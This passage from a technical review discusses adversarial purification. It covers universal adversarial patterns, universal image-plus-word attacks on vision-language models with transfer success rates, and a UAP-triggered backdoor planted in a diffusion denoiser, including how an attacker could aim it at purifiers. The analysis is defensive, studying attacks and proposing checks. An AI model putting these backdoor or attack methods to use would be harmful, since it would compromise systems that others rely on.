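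Using one pattern for many pictures creates a further weakness. An editor who collects enough protected pictures can estimate the pattern by averaging them and then subtract it, as a defender can with a reused attack. An editor with access to the protection tool can get the pattern directly by applying the tool to a single plain grey picture. The paper's response is that its method can produce many different patterns for the same target. This helps only if the owner varies the pattern from picture to picture, which gives up part of the simplicity of a universal pattern.

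### Vision-language models

Models that combine images and text pose a different problem for a purifier, because an attacker can also change the text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* combines a universal image pattern with a universal replacement word. It also tests the two separately, which gives an idea of how much a purifier could achieve, although the experiments don't include one.

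The image pattern has a budget of 12/255, and the attacker replaces the most important word of each text with a word chosen in advance. The authors computed the pattern and the replacement word on one CLIP model and tested them on others. They used 31,783 captioned photographs from Flickr30K for training and testing. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when a model searched for the photograph that matched a caption.

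| Model under attack | Image pattern only | Replaced word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 88.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| ALBEF | 21.2% | 58.0% | 70.3% |
| TCL | 24.4% | 69.1% | 77.0% |

A perfect image purifier would reduce the combined attack to the replaced word alone. For ALBEF, that means lowering the success rate from 70.3% to 58.0%. Most of the harm would remain even though the purifier had done everything it could. (Replacing the key word of a caption changes what it asks for, so a high success rate is less remarkable than it looks.)

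The image pattern does little harm in some tasks. In visual grounding, where a model has to find the object that a phrase describes, ALBEF scored 51.2% on one test set without an attack and between 48.5% and 50.5% under four earlier image-only UAPs computed on CLIP. A purifier could restore at most 2.7 points here, and it might easily lower the score by more than that by redrawing small objects. It could restore more in captioning, where the image pattern reduced the quality score of BLIP's captions from 131.4 to 106.6 and the attacker has no input caption to tamper with.

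A direct test would compare such a model's answers on clean and attacked images, with and without a purifier in front of it. The highly transferable pattern by Huang and colleagues would be a good attack to use, as would UnivIntruder, which remained partly effective against classifiers protected by DiffPure and fooled several commercial services. The test should include questions about small objects and printed words, because a denoiser could make these unrecognizable without changing the label a classifier gives the whole scene.

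### A trigger planted in the denoiser

All of these uses assume that the denoiser is trustworthy. *UIBDiffusion* (2025) describes a way to plant a backdoor in a diffusion model, using a UAP as the trigger. The attacker trains the model on a mixture of ordinary and manipulated examples. The model then generates normal pictures from ordinary noise, but produces a picture the attacker chose when the noise contains the trigger. Earlier backdoors used visible triggers such as a grey box or a pair of glasses, whereas a UAP is too faint to notice.

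The trigger doesn't work on a model that hasn't been tampered with. "Universal" here means that the same trigger works on many images and that an attacker can plant it in many types of diffusion model.

This matters for purification because defenders often download their denoisers. An attacker who has tampered with one could add the trigger to a photograph so that purification itself causes the damage. The noise would probably not hide the trigger, because a detector given both the pattern and the photograph can still easily detect a full-strength pattern at DiffPure's usual settings. A network trained to respond to the trigger has only the pattern, but that detector succeeds by a large margin, which leaves room for a less informed one.

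The published backdoor is less certain to work this way, because it takes effect when generation starts from noise alone, while a purifier starts from a photograph with a moderate amount of noise added. An attacker targeting purifiers would probably train the backdoor for that situation, for instance by teaching the denoiser to turn any photograph with the trigger into a picture of a toaster.

The usual tests of a purifier would not reveal such a backdoor. Clean accuracy would be normal because clean images don't contain the trigger, and robust accuracy would be normal under any attack that didn't find it. Checking the downloaded file against the publisher's checksum detects later tampering, but not manipulated training data or a dishonest publisher. A defender can train the diffusion model on data they control, but this takes a lot of compute for large photographs. They can also purify each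 image with two denoisers from unrelated sources and compare the classifier's labels. This doubles the running time, and because purifiers without a backdoor also change some labels, the defender would first have to measure how often the two disagree on clean images.
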